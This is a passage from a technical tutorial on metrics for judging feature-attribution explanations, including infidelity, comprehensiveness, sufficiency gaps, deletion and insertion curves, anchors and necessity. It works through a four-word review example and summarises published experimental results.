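A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0, but the result depends heavily on the masks. Suppose every mask removes a single word. The leave-one-out vector (0, 0, 3, 1) gives the exact fall in output from removing each word, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley vector (4, 4, 3, 1) predicts a fall of 4 for A and for B, but the actual fall is 0 for both, so its infidelity is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8.

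All 16 masks are now equally likely to be drawn. Both vectors predict the effects of C and D exactly, so only A and B can cause errors.

- In a quarter of the masks, A and B both stay, and both vectors are right.
- In half of the masks, exactly one of them goes and the other makes up for it. The leave-one-out vector correctly predicts no fall from this, while the Shapley vector predicts 4, a squared error of 16.
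- In the last quarter, both go and the score loses 8 points. The Shapley vector is right, while the leave-one-out vector predicts no loss, a squared error of 64.

The infidelity is now 16 for leave-one-out values and 8 for Shapley values, so the order has reversed. Squaring the errors also affects the result, because it gives a few large errors more weight than many smaller ones. The leave-one-out vector is exactly right on 12 masks and the Shapley vector on only 8, but the leave-one-out vector's errors are larger. With absolute errors, the two would tie at 2.

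Least squares gives the vector with the lowest infidelity under uniform masks, (3.2, 3.2, 2.2, 0.2). Its infidelity is 4.8, lower than that of either earlier vector. But its values for C and D are wrong, because C always adds exactly 3 points and D always adds exactly 1. Crediting A and B separately makes the predictions too high on average, and lowering C and D by 0.8 points each partly compensates. So a lower infidelity does not mean that each attribution is closer to the truth.

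Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar explanations each minimise infidelity for some choice of masks:

- If each mask removes one feature, leave-one-out values are optimal.
- If each change is a tiny adjustment to one feature, the optimum approaches the gradient.
- If the masks follow the Shapley kernel, a distribution that favours removing very few features or nearly all of them, Shapley values are optimal.
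- If the only mask removes everything, any vector with the sum property is optimal. For the review, even (0, 0, 0, 12) would score a perfect 0.

DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists a version of that last check in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics. This version compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the score and its baseline. It takes little compute, but as the last vector shows, it doesn't show whether the method credited the right features.

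In image experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed square patches, because removing scattered pixels removes little information when their neighbours remain. They also built an explanation to minimise infidelity under these same square masks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, its infidelity was 2.27, against 5.78 for approximate Shapley values and about 16 for gradients and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the design guaranteed their explanation the lowest infidelity. When they switched to Shapley-kernel masks, the approximate Shapley values had the lowest infidelity. The scores also have squared units, so comparing an infidelity of 16 on one model with 0.25 on another doesn't show which model has the better explanations.

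A small study with people gives some independent support for infidelity as a measure. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying only on the picture and the other only on the caption. They asked 16 people to work out from an explanation whether the model had used the picture or the caption. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, compared with 53% for integrated gradients and 47% for plain gradients, both close to chance. Infidelity ranked the explanations in the same order. However, the masks in this study removed either the picture or the caption, which matched exactly the distinction people were asked to make.

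### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask only whether larger predicted falls go with larger actual ones. They fix a number n, draw random sets S of n features, and replace each set with baseline values. The score is the Pearson correlation, over the sets, between the two falls:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S| = n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

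A value of 1 means the actual falls lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the predicted ones. For n = 2, the review has six pairs of words. The actual falls are 8 for A and B, 4 for C and D, 3 for C with either A or B, and 1 for D with either A or B. In the same order, the Shapley vector predicts 8, 4, 7 and 5, and the leave-one-out vector predicts 0, 4, 3 and 1.

| Test on the review | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 3, 1) | Shapley (4, 4, 3, 1) |
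|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) | 0 | 8 |
| Infidelity, all masks (lower is better) | 16 | 8 |
| Correlation, n = 1 (higher is better) | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Correlation, n = 2 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correlation, n = 3 | −0.66 | 0.93 |

The leave-one-out vector is exactly right for five of the six pairs, but its correlation for pairs is negative because it completely misses the largest fall. With so few sets, that one error outweighs the five correct predictions. A published correlation therefore means little without its value of n.

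The correlation also ignores the scale of the attributions. Doubling the Shapley vector to (8, 8, 6, 2) leaves every correlation unchanged, although the attributions now add up to 24 points for a score of 12. Infidelity does reflect the change, rising from 8 to 78.5 over all masks. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the original vector also leaves the correlation unchanged, since it lowers the total for each set by the same n points. The result, (3, 3, 2, 0), would suggest that D contributes nothing. This insensitivity is harmless if the reader wants only relative importance, but not if the reader will interpret the attributions as points.

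Yeh and colleagues replaced correlation with squared error partly because squared error is easier to optimise. Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling can make their estimate inaccurate. A hundred features have about 17 trillion subsets of size 10, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. The correlation is also undefined if every removal lowers the model's score by the same amount, and it may reflect little more than noise if the falls vary only slightly.

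### Comprehensiveness

Tests of dependence need only a rationale or a ranking. The simplest is comprehensiveness. For a rationale R, DeYoung and colleagues compute it from the model's probability for its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A negative value means that the model became more confident without the supposed evidence. Using points instead of probabilities, three two-word rationales for the review score as follows:

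- {A, B}, the top two words by Shapley value, scores 8. Only C and D remain, worth 4 points.
- {C, D}, the top two by leave-one-out value, scores 4.
- {A, C} scores 3, because B still supplies the 8 points.

Redundant features can make a rationale's low score misleading. The rationale {A, C} includes one word from the pair that supplies most of the score, along with the next most valuable word, yet it ranks last. Its low score correctly reflects that it leaves out some of the evidence, B, but doesn't show that the model ignores A.

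A saturated score, one so close to its limit that it can barely respond, causes a different problem. Suppose the classifier converts its points into a probability with the standard logistic curve, centred on the threshold of 4. The full review gets 0.9997. Deleting C and D lowers that only to 0.982, while deleting A and B lowers it to 0.5. {A, B} is twice as comprehensive as {C, D} in points, but about 28 times as comprehensive in probability. Neither scale is wrong, but on the probability scale, evidence the model could do without seems to count for almost nothing.

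Longer rationales usually have an advantage too, because deleting them removes more of the text. DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The same percentage gives very different numbers of tokens across their datasets. The top 5% is less than one token in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, and about 238 tokens in Evidence Inference, which uses full medical articles averaging 4,761 tokens.

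DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs, as a baseline for interpreting the other scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random rankings 0.034, while LIME reached 0.212. On Evidence Inference, attention scored −0.002 and random rankings −0.001. No method exceeded 0.05 on that dataset or on BoolQ. Inputs in both were too long for BERT, so the researchers used a simpler and much less accurate model. They note that the measures separate explanations poorly when the model performs poorly.

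### Perturbation and deletion curves

Instead of choosing a few lengths, a researcher can remove features one after another and plot the score at each step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced this procedure for heat maps of photographs. They remove the most relevant region first, then the next, and so on for L steps, and compute the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

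$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr] \Bigr\rangle.$$

Here x^(k) is the image after k removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. A higher AOPC is better, because a good ranking makes the score drop sharply after the first few removals.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use the area under the same kind of curve as their deletion score, where lower is better. For one input, with the same steps and evenly weighted averages, the AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve, so the two measures rank explanations identically.

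The review gives these curves:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 word | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: A, B, C, D | 12 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Leave-one-out: C, D, A, B | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4.6 |

The Shapley order scores higher overall, although its first deletion has no effect. If the test stopped after one word, the leave-one-out order would lead by 1.5 to 0, but after two words the Shapley order would lead by 2.67 to 2.33. When features are redundant, the stopping point can determine which order scores higher, and tests on real images often stop early.

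Samek and colleagues, for instance, replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random values. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network while preserving its total, had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The researchers had helped to devise LRP, but the test doesn't use its rules.

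On the SUN397 dataset, heat maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that these images differ from the classifier's training images, which makes its local gradients unreliable. On the two datasets of scenes, every method also did less well relative to random removal than on ImageNet photographs, which usually centre on an object. Cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so removing a few regions still leaves some of it, as in the example of A and B.

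*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that heat maps with sharp peaks also tend to score well on deletion, because each step removes a small, important area. Spread-out maps do better on insertion, the reverse procedure of adding features to a blank or blurred image. As the maps in the paper's experiments became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

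The choice of replacement also matters here. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions barely changed a good classifier's output, because the classifier could fill in the details from their surroundings. They therefore used constant values for deletion, although this made the images more artificial.

### Prediction gap on important features

For tables of data there is often no natural way to delete a column, so Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, an open-source framework for benchmarking explanations, use the prediction gap on important features (PGI). It adds random noise to the k highest-ranked features, leaves the others alone, and averages the size of the change in the model's output:

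$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|s(x) - s(x')|\,\bigr].$$

The noisy copies x' differ from x only in the top k features. A larger gap is better. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) adapts the measure to text by deleting the top k words instead of adding noise, and summarises the results across values of k as the area under the curve.

PGI differs from comprehensiveness because it takes an absolute value. Suppose the review had a fifth word, E, that lowered its score by 3. Deleting E would raise the score by 3, so E alone would have a comprehensiveness of −3 but a PGI of 3. PGI therefore suits an explanation meant to list the most influential features in either direction, but it can't show whether a feature supported or opposed the answer.

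Another difficulty is that the result depends on the width of the noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 when feature X1 is above 0 and ignores feature X2. At the point (2, 2), the right explanation ranks X1 first. Noise in X2 never changes the output, so an explanation that ranks X2 first correctly gets a PGI of 0. Noise in X1 changes the output only if it pushes X1 below 0. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that happens in about 2% of draws, so the right explanation gets a PGI of only 0.02. With half that standard deviation, its PGI would be practically 0, the same as the wrong explanation's. Wider noise increases the gap, but the paper found that PGI was unstable at large widths too.

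### Soundness and completeness

Because all these tests of dependence use only the order of the features, very different attributions can get the same result. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both rank the features in the same order, so their deletion curves are identical. But the first vector gives the third feature somewhat more importance than the others, while the second gives it almost all the importance.

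Li and colleagues propose two measures that take the values into account. Let H be the set of features with positive attributions, and P the set of features that carry predictive information for the model, with q_i the amount that feature i carries. Then

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H \cap P}\phi_i}{\sum_{i \in H}\phi_i}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H \cap P} q_i}{\sum_{i \in P} q_i}.$$

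Soundness is the share of the attribution that goes to features the model uses, and completeness is the share of the predictive information that the explanation captures. (This sense of "completeness" is unrelated to the sum property.) The leave-one-out vector is fully sound, because the model uses C and D, but it is incomplete, because it gives no attribution to A and B. The Shapley vector is both sound and complete.

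P and q_i are unknown in practice, so Li and colleagues estimate them from the model's accuracy. They assume that the set of features that makes the model more accurate contains more predictive information. To estimate soundness, they start with empty inputs and restore features in order of attribution. If a new batch raises accuracy by less than a small threshold, they count its features as non-predictive. They stop once accuracy reaches a chosen level, then compute the share of the restored attribution that belongs to the other restored features.

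Redundancy can also distort this procedure's results. Suppose we apply it to the review, using the score in place of accuracy. Restoring A adds 8 points, and restoring B then adds nothing, so B counts as non-predictive even though the model uses it. Because the Shapley vector gave B 4 of its 12 points, its estimated soundness is only 0.67, while the leave-one-out vector's estimated soundness remains perfect.

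### Comprehensiveness scores of pruned language models

Comprehensiveness is still used for language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used it to study pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer resources to run. They took five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 attention layers from each, starting with the layers that changed their inputs least. At each stage they computed explanations with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled masks. They tested up to 200 examples from each of eight datasets, deleted the top 10% to 50% of tokens, and averaged over three random seeds.

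The table gives some of their results for LIME on BoolQ and on SST-2, a two-way sentiment task.

| Attention layers removed | Llama-3 8B on BoolQ: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Qwen-3 8B on BoolQ: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Llama-2 7B on SST-2: accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.866 | 0.603 | 0.494 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.863 | 0.596 | 0.491 | 0.200 |
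| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.862 | 0.545 | 0.491 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.857 | 0.546 | 0.491 | 0.123 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.811 | 0.410 | 0.491 | −0.012 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.729 | 0.396 | 0.491 | 0.246 |

For Qwen-3, comprehensiveness mostly fell as accuracy fell. For Llama-3, removing one layer cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters while accuracy stayed the same, and removing three more layers restored most of it. Llama-2 performed no better than chance on SST-2 throughout, yet its comprehensiveness ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.246.

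Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. The claim about accuracy is well supported, but it is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. A less confident model has a lower maximum comprehensiveness, so the score can fall even if the explanation is as good as before. They recognise this and suggest that lower confidence explains part of the decline. They also found that agreement with words highlighted by human annotators stayed fairly stable under pruning, which they attribute to the ranking of features staying mostly the same. So at least some of the change in comprehensiveness probably came from how the pruned models react to deleted words, rather than from LIME selecting worse ones.

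Their choice of features may add to the instability. They ranked the tokens of the prompt along with those of the text, so a deletion could remove part of the instructions. The model's confidence may then fall because the input no longer makes the question clear.

Samek and colleagues had already observed that these scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. As a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AOPC of its heat maps rose along with its accuracy. They saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labelled data. Because the scores depend on the model, a difference in comprehensiveness or AOPC is easiest to interpret when both explanations describe the same model.

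## Testing whether the named features support the output alone

Removing the named features shows whether the output depends on them. Researchers test whether those features are enough to support the output by themselves by keeping them and removing the rest of the input.

### The sufficiency gap

The simplest measure is the sufficiency gap of DeYoung and colleagues. For a rationale R, it is the fall in the score when only R remains:

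$$\text{gap}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R).$$

Lower is better. The full review scores 12, and deleting everything outside each two-word rationale gives:

- {A, C} alone scores 11, a gap of 1.
- {A, B} alone scores 8, a gap of 4.
- {C, D} alone scores 4, a gap of 8.

{A, C} had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three because B could replace the missing A. The same redundancy helps {A, C} in this test, since one synonym gives the full 8 points and leaves the second place for C, while {A, B} uses both places on the same 8 points.

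With the same replacement rule, the gap of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of all the features it leaves out. The gap of 4 for {A, B} is the comprehensiveness of {C, D}. A small gap therefore means that removing the omitted features barely lowers the score. This can happen even when those features are influential, because their effects can cancel out. If the review had a fifth word, E, that lowered the score by 3, the full score would be 9 and the gap of {A, B} would shrink from 4 to 1, although the rationale would now omit three influential words instead of two.

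The gap measures a difference in score, not in label. {C, D} has the largest gap of the three sets, but its 4 points are just enough for the classifier to output "positive".

DeYoung and colleagues average the gap over the same five rationale lengths as comprehensiveness, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. This is a hard test for short texts. For the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, three of the five rationales contain at most about two tokens. LIME's average gap on e-SNLI was 0.389, compared with 0.487 for random rankings and 0.583 for attention weights. On film reviews, which average 774 tokens, the gap was 0.093 for LIME, 0.097 for attention and 0.330 for random rankings. Of the three methods tested, only LIME beat random rankings on all seven datasets.

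Some gaps were negative. On BoolQ, LIME's gap was −0.154, so the model was more confident in its answer when given only LIME's selection than when given the whole passage. The selection may have left out distracting text, or the model may respond erratically to fragments. The second explanation is plausible because this model performed poorly on the task.

DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute the gap for models that extract a snippet and then predict from it alone. They regard these snippets as faithful by construction, since the predictor sees nothing else. But the choice of snippet can itself reveal the label, as in Jethani and colleagues' one-pixel example.

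### Insertion curves

For images, Petsiuk and colleagues pair their deletion curve with an insertion curve. They start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels in order of attributed importance, and plot the probability of the original class. The insertion score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. With evenly weighted steps, this score equals the class's probability on the original image minus the average sufficiency gap over all lengths.

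For the review, we can start with no words and add them one at a time. The last column gives the AOPC when we delete the words in the same order.

| Order | No words | 1 word | 2 | 3 | 4 | Insertion score | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: A, B, C, D | 0 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Leave-one-out: C, D, A, B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| A, C, D, B | 0 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

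The order A, C, D, B has the highest possible insertion score but a worse deletion score than either of the other two. Leaving the redundant word until last helps insertion but hurts deletion, because a good deletion order removes both synonyms early.

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because a blank one can create evidence that the original image lacks. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch restored to a plain grey canvas as a balloon. Blurring raised the insertion scores of every method they tested. They use constant values for deletion, so their insertion and deletion scores differ in what stands in for the missing pixels as well as in whether pixels are added or removed.

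*Making Sense of Dependence* recommends deletion over insertion. Deletion starts from the real image, so its first steps test the model close to the input being explained, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from it. This objection to insertion is reasonable, though the paper's own attribution method also does best on deletion. However, a deletion curve can't show a user which features are enough for the output.

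### Prediction gap on unimportant features

For tabular data, the OpenXAI benchmark uses the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), the counterpart to its prediction gap on important features. PGU leaves the k highest-ranked features unchanged, adds random noise to the others, and averages the absolute change in the output. Lower values are better. Because PGU averages absolute changes over many draws, opposing features cancel out less easily than in the sufficiency gap.

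PGU is also sensitive to the width of the noise. For the model that uses only feature X1, with the same input and noise as before and k = 1, the explanation that correctly ranks X1 first gets a PGU of 0 and the one that ranks X2 first gets about 0.02, so both look excellent. Noise leaves the other features near their original values, so a low PGU shows that the output is stable under small changes to them, but not that the named features would support the output if the others were missing.

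### Fixed replacements, probable replacements and all replacements

"These features are enough" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the output stays the same under one fixed replacement of the other features, such as deletion or a blur. A broader claim is that the output stays the same with high probability when the other features vary at random. The strongest is that it stays the same whatever allowed values the other features take.

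The best-known method for the probabilistic claim comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". Its precision is the chance that the model f gives its original label to an altered input z that still satisfies the rule R:

$$\text{prec}(R) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid R)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr] \geq \tau.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95. For text, they replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It samples altered inputs until it can determine with reasonable confidence whether a candidate's precision reaches τ. A rule that lists the whole input always passes but applies to almost no other inputs, so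 the search chooses the passing rule with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs a rule applies to.

Precision and the sufficiency gap can lead to different conclusions. Suppose A and B always appear together, in half of all reviews, D appears in 90% of reviews whether or not they contain A and B, and C is unrelated to the rest. {C} alone scores 3, so deleting the other words turns the label negative. But a random review containing C gets a negative label only if A, B and D are all missing, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. {C} therefore has a precision of 0.95 and qualifies as an anchor.

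{A} meets even the strongest standard because any review with A scores at least 8. {C, D} also meets it because any review with both words scores at least 4. If the classifier also subtracted 3 points for a rare word E, {C, D} would still pass the deletion test and almost every random draw, but a review with C, D and E would score 1. Logicians call the smallest sets that pass in every case prime implicants, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) lists "abductive explanations" and "sufficient reasons" as later names for them. Proving that a set passes in every case usually requires formal verification of the model.

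One practical advantage of anchors is that a reader can see when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. With one anchor, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right. But on data about reoffending, both groups were right about 98% of the time. After a second explanation on the income data, LIME users were slightly more accurate than anchor users, at 90% against 87%.

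An anchor becomes long when the model is undecided. When a model gave a person a 0.57 probability of being in the higher income group, the rule needed nine conditions, including age, occupation, race and country. The precision guarantee is not absolute either, because it is based on samples. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) ran Anchors on 100 credit applications with a precision threshold of 0.9, and 14% of the rules fell below it. The default setting they used allows a failure rate of 10%.

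### Sufficiency across real inputs

Random replacements can produce inputs that the model would never meet in use. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid the problem by comparing real inputs with one another. Suppose a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Then other photographs with zebras should get the same label. The sufficiency of the explanation e(x) is the chance that they do:

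$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr],$$

where μ is the distribution of inputs that the model meets. If the altered inputs in Anchors come from μ, this is the same as an anchor's precision.

Their second measure, consistency, uses only inputs that receive the same explanation as x, so the condition becomes e(x′) = e(x). A zebra photograph whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree" counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not towards its consistency. In the review example, suppose an explainer names A whenever it is present, and otherwise names C. The sufficiency of "C" is 0.95, as before. But the explainer names C only in reviews that lack both A and B, and those are positive only if D is present, so the consistency of "C" is 0.90.

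Sufficiency requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to another input. A rule provides one, but an attribution vector usually doesn't, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only consistency for LIME and Shapley values. They prove that Shapley values are perfectly consistent, because the sum property means that two inputs with the same vector must have the same score. But perfect consistency is easy to achieve. An explainer that always assigned the whole score to the last word would also have the sum property, and so be just as consistent.

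To estimate either measure, a researcher draws n inputs and looks up, for each one, how many of the others its explanation applies to and what share of those have the same predicted label. (For consistency, "applies to" means that the two explanations are identical.) The estimate is the average share, with a zero for any explanation that matches no other input in the sample. Its mean squared error is at most ε if

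$$n \geq K \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon},$$

where K is the number of different explanations the system can give. With 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), the formula asks for about 14 million inputs. In practice far fewer can do. Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, so that both measures were exactly 1, and the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 inputs.

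If every explanation is different, no sample is large enough. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that an explainer with a sufficiency of 1 can then be indistinguishable from one with a sufficiency of 0.5. They compared four ways of highlighting words in film reviews for a linear classifier:

| Highlighted words | Estimated sufficiency | Estimated consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.71 | 0.69 |
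| Anchors | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| First word | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The true value for highlighting everything is 1 on both measures, but no two reviews share all their words, so the estimator never finds a match. The same problem affects Shapley values, whose estimated consistency on income data was 0.02 although the true value is 1. Coarse rounding produced repeated vectors and raised the estimate to 0.95, but on chess positions the same rounding left it at 0. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the explanations are poor or that they are too varied to check.

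The results also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one and Shapley values in the other. Dasgupta and colleagues note that other researchers, including Hase and colleagues, use "sufficiency" in a different sense, so sufficiency values from the two lines of work aren't comparable.

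### Sufficiency and necessity

A condition can guarantee a label without being the only route to it. Watson and colleagues define the sufficiency of a condition c for a label y, and its necessity, as

$$PS(c, y) = \Pr[f(z) = y \mid c], \qquad PN(c, y) = \Pr[c \mid f(z) = y].$$

They compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall, treating c as a simple classifier that predicts the model's label. Suppose C appears in half of all reviews, with the other frequencies as before. A review is positive if it contains both A and B or both C and D, which makes 72.5% of reviews positive. The sufficiency of A is 1. Its necessity is 0.5/0.725, or 0.69, because the other 31% of positive reviews get their label from C and D.

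In logic, "A is necessary for a positive label" can mean either that every positive review contains A or that every review without A is negative, and the two statements are equivalent. The corresponding probabilities can differ. Here, 69% of positive reviews contain A, while 55% of reviews without A are negative. Watson and colleagues use the first measure. Removal tests such as comprehensiveness are closer to the second, since they measure what happens when the feature is absent.

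Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, lists every minimal set of conditions that reaches a chosen sufficiency. It then reports the sets' joint necessity, which is the fraction of cases with the label being explained that they cover together. For the review classifier, with the sufficiency threshold at 1, LENS lists {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and their joint necessity is 1. Anchors would return only one of these sets. Because LENS has to examine all combinations, Watson and colleagues reduced emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and subject line, before applying it to a spam filter. They acknowledge that it can't handle raw images.

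They also show that the value function behind Shapley values, the score with only a set S kept, is a measure of sufficiency. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set. However, the features with the highest Shapley values may not form the most sufficient set of their size. In the review, those features are A and B, with a gap of 4, while {A, C} has a gap of 1. On credit and spam data, the best LENS set of each size from one to nine was more sufficient than the same number of features with the highest estimated Shapley values. LENS selects its sets by sufficiency, so the result mainly shows how much sufficiency can be lost by choosing features from an individual ranking.

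*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* looks for sets that do both jobs. It calls a set sufficient if the output from that set alone is close to the original output, and necessary if the output from everything else is close to the baseline, the output with no features kept. This is stricter than a high comprehensiveness, because removal must bring the score nearly all the way down. The two distances combine into one quantity to minimise:

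$$\Delta(R) = \alpha\,|s(x) - s(x_R)| + (1-\alpha)\,|s(x_{\setminus R}) - s(\varnothing)|.$$

The weight α runs from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. For the review, with deletion and a baseline of 0:

| Rationale | Distance from sufficiency | Distance from necessity | Equal mix (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| {A, B} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {C, D} | 8 | 8 | 8 |
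| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among pairs, {A, B} is best when α is below 0.625 and {A, C} is best when it is above. Allowing a third word removes the need to choose, because {A, B, C} is within 1 point on both sufficiency and necessity. It contains {A, C}, the smallest set within 1 point of sufficiency. The paper proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the necessary set solves the combined problem if it contains the sufficient set.

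The difference between sufficient and necessary sets matters to a doctor reading a heat map. On brain scans with several haemorrhages, the paper's sufficient sets marked one or two but never all, because the classifier needs only one to report a haemorrhage. The necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage. For a classifier that detects smiles, the sufficient set was the mouth alone. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth to fit it, the new mouth also smiled, because the eyes and dimples still implied a smile.

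### Searching for sufficient rationales

If a small sufficiency gap is the goal, a researcher can search for rationales that minimise it instead of deriving them from attributions. Hase and colleagues tested this on six text datasets, typically allowing every method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. The simplest competitor was random search, which keeps the best of many random rationales. Their own method, parallel local search, works as follows:

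1. Start ten separate searches, each from a random rationale.
2. In each search, propose a similar rationale that it hasn't tried before.
3. Move to the new rationale only if its score is better.
4. When the budget runs out, return the best rationale found.

The table shows average sufficiency gaps, in percentage points, for models whose training included masked inputs. The averages cover rationales containing 5% to 50% of the tokens.

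| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 31.0 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.6 | 6.1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | 3.0 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | 0.4 | 6.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.9 | 3.3 | −6.0 | −9.8 |

Only parallel local search consistently beat random search. Over these five datasets, with both ordinary and specially trained models, LIME did worse than random search on the sufficiency gap in nine of ten comparisons, though it did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten. Two searches guided by direct access to the model's gradients also did worse than random search on the sufficiency gap.

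Anchors did poorly although it is designed to find sufficient conditions. It looks for rules that preserve the label under random replacements, while this test measures confidence after attention masking. Random search and parallel local search also had an advantage over LIME because they optimise the score used to rank the methods. The experiment is good evidence about how to obtain a small gap, but weaker evidence about which method best describes what the model does with the full text. On Evidence Inference, the best-scoring rationales made the model 20 points more confident than the whole article did, so they may partly reflect a search for fragments that raise its confidence.

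Hsia and colleagues showed in 2023 that the scores can rise sharply while the explanations stay the same. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* extended direct optimisation to images, using gradients to fit a mask to each brain scan. On 20 scans, several standard attribution methods found small sufficient sets at low cut-offs, but only masks optimised for necessity, alone or together with sufficiency, passed the necessity test.

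## Testing whether attributions predict interventions they have not seen

An attribution vector is sufficient if someone who has only its numbers can predict the model's score under new masks. We can test this on masks we didn't use to compute the attributions.

### Held-out prediction step by step

1. Draw some training masks. The usual choice is uniform masks, which keep or remove each feature by the toss of a coin.
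2. Run the model on each masked input and record the score.
3. Compute the attributions. Many methods fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the recorded scores from the masks, and use its coefficients as the attributions.
4. Draw fresh test masks, and for each one add up the attributions of the features it keeps.
5. Run the model on the test masks and compare its scores with the predictions.

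The test masks must differ from the training masks because a surrogate can reproduce the scores it was fitted to and still be wrong about the rest. An additive surrogate for the four-word review has five unknowns, which are the four attributions and an intercept, its prediction for an empty review. Suppose the training masks are the full review and the four versions with one word missing. The leave-one-out vector (0, 0, 3, 1) with an intercept of 8 matches all five scores exactly. But its predictions are 8 points too high for the four remaining masks that remove both A and B. Over all eleven remaining masks, its squared error is larger than if it had predicted their average score every time.

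### Rank correlation and R-squared

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares the order of the predictions with the order of the actual scores. For test masks z^(1) to z^(m), it is

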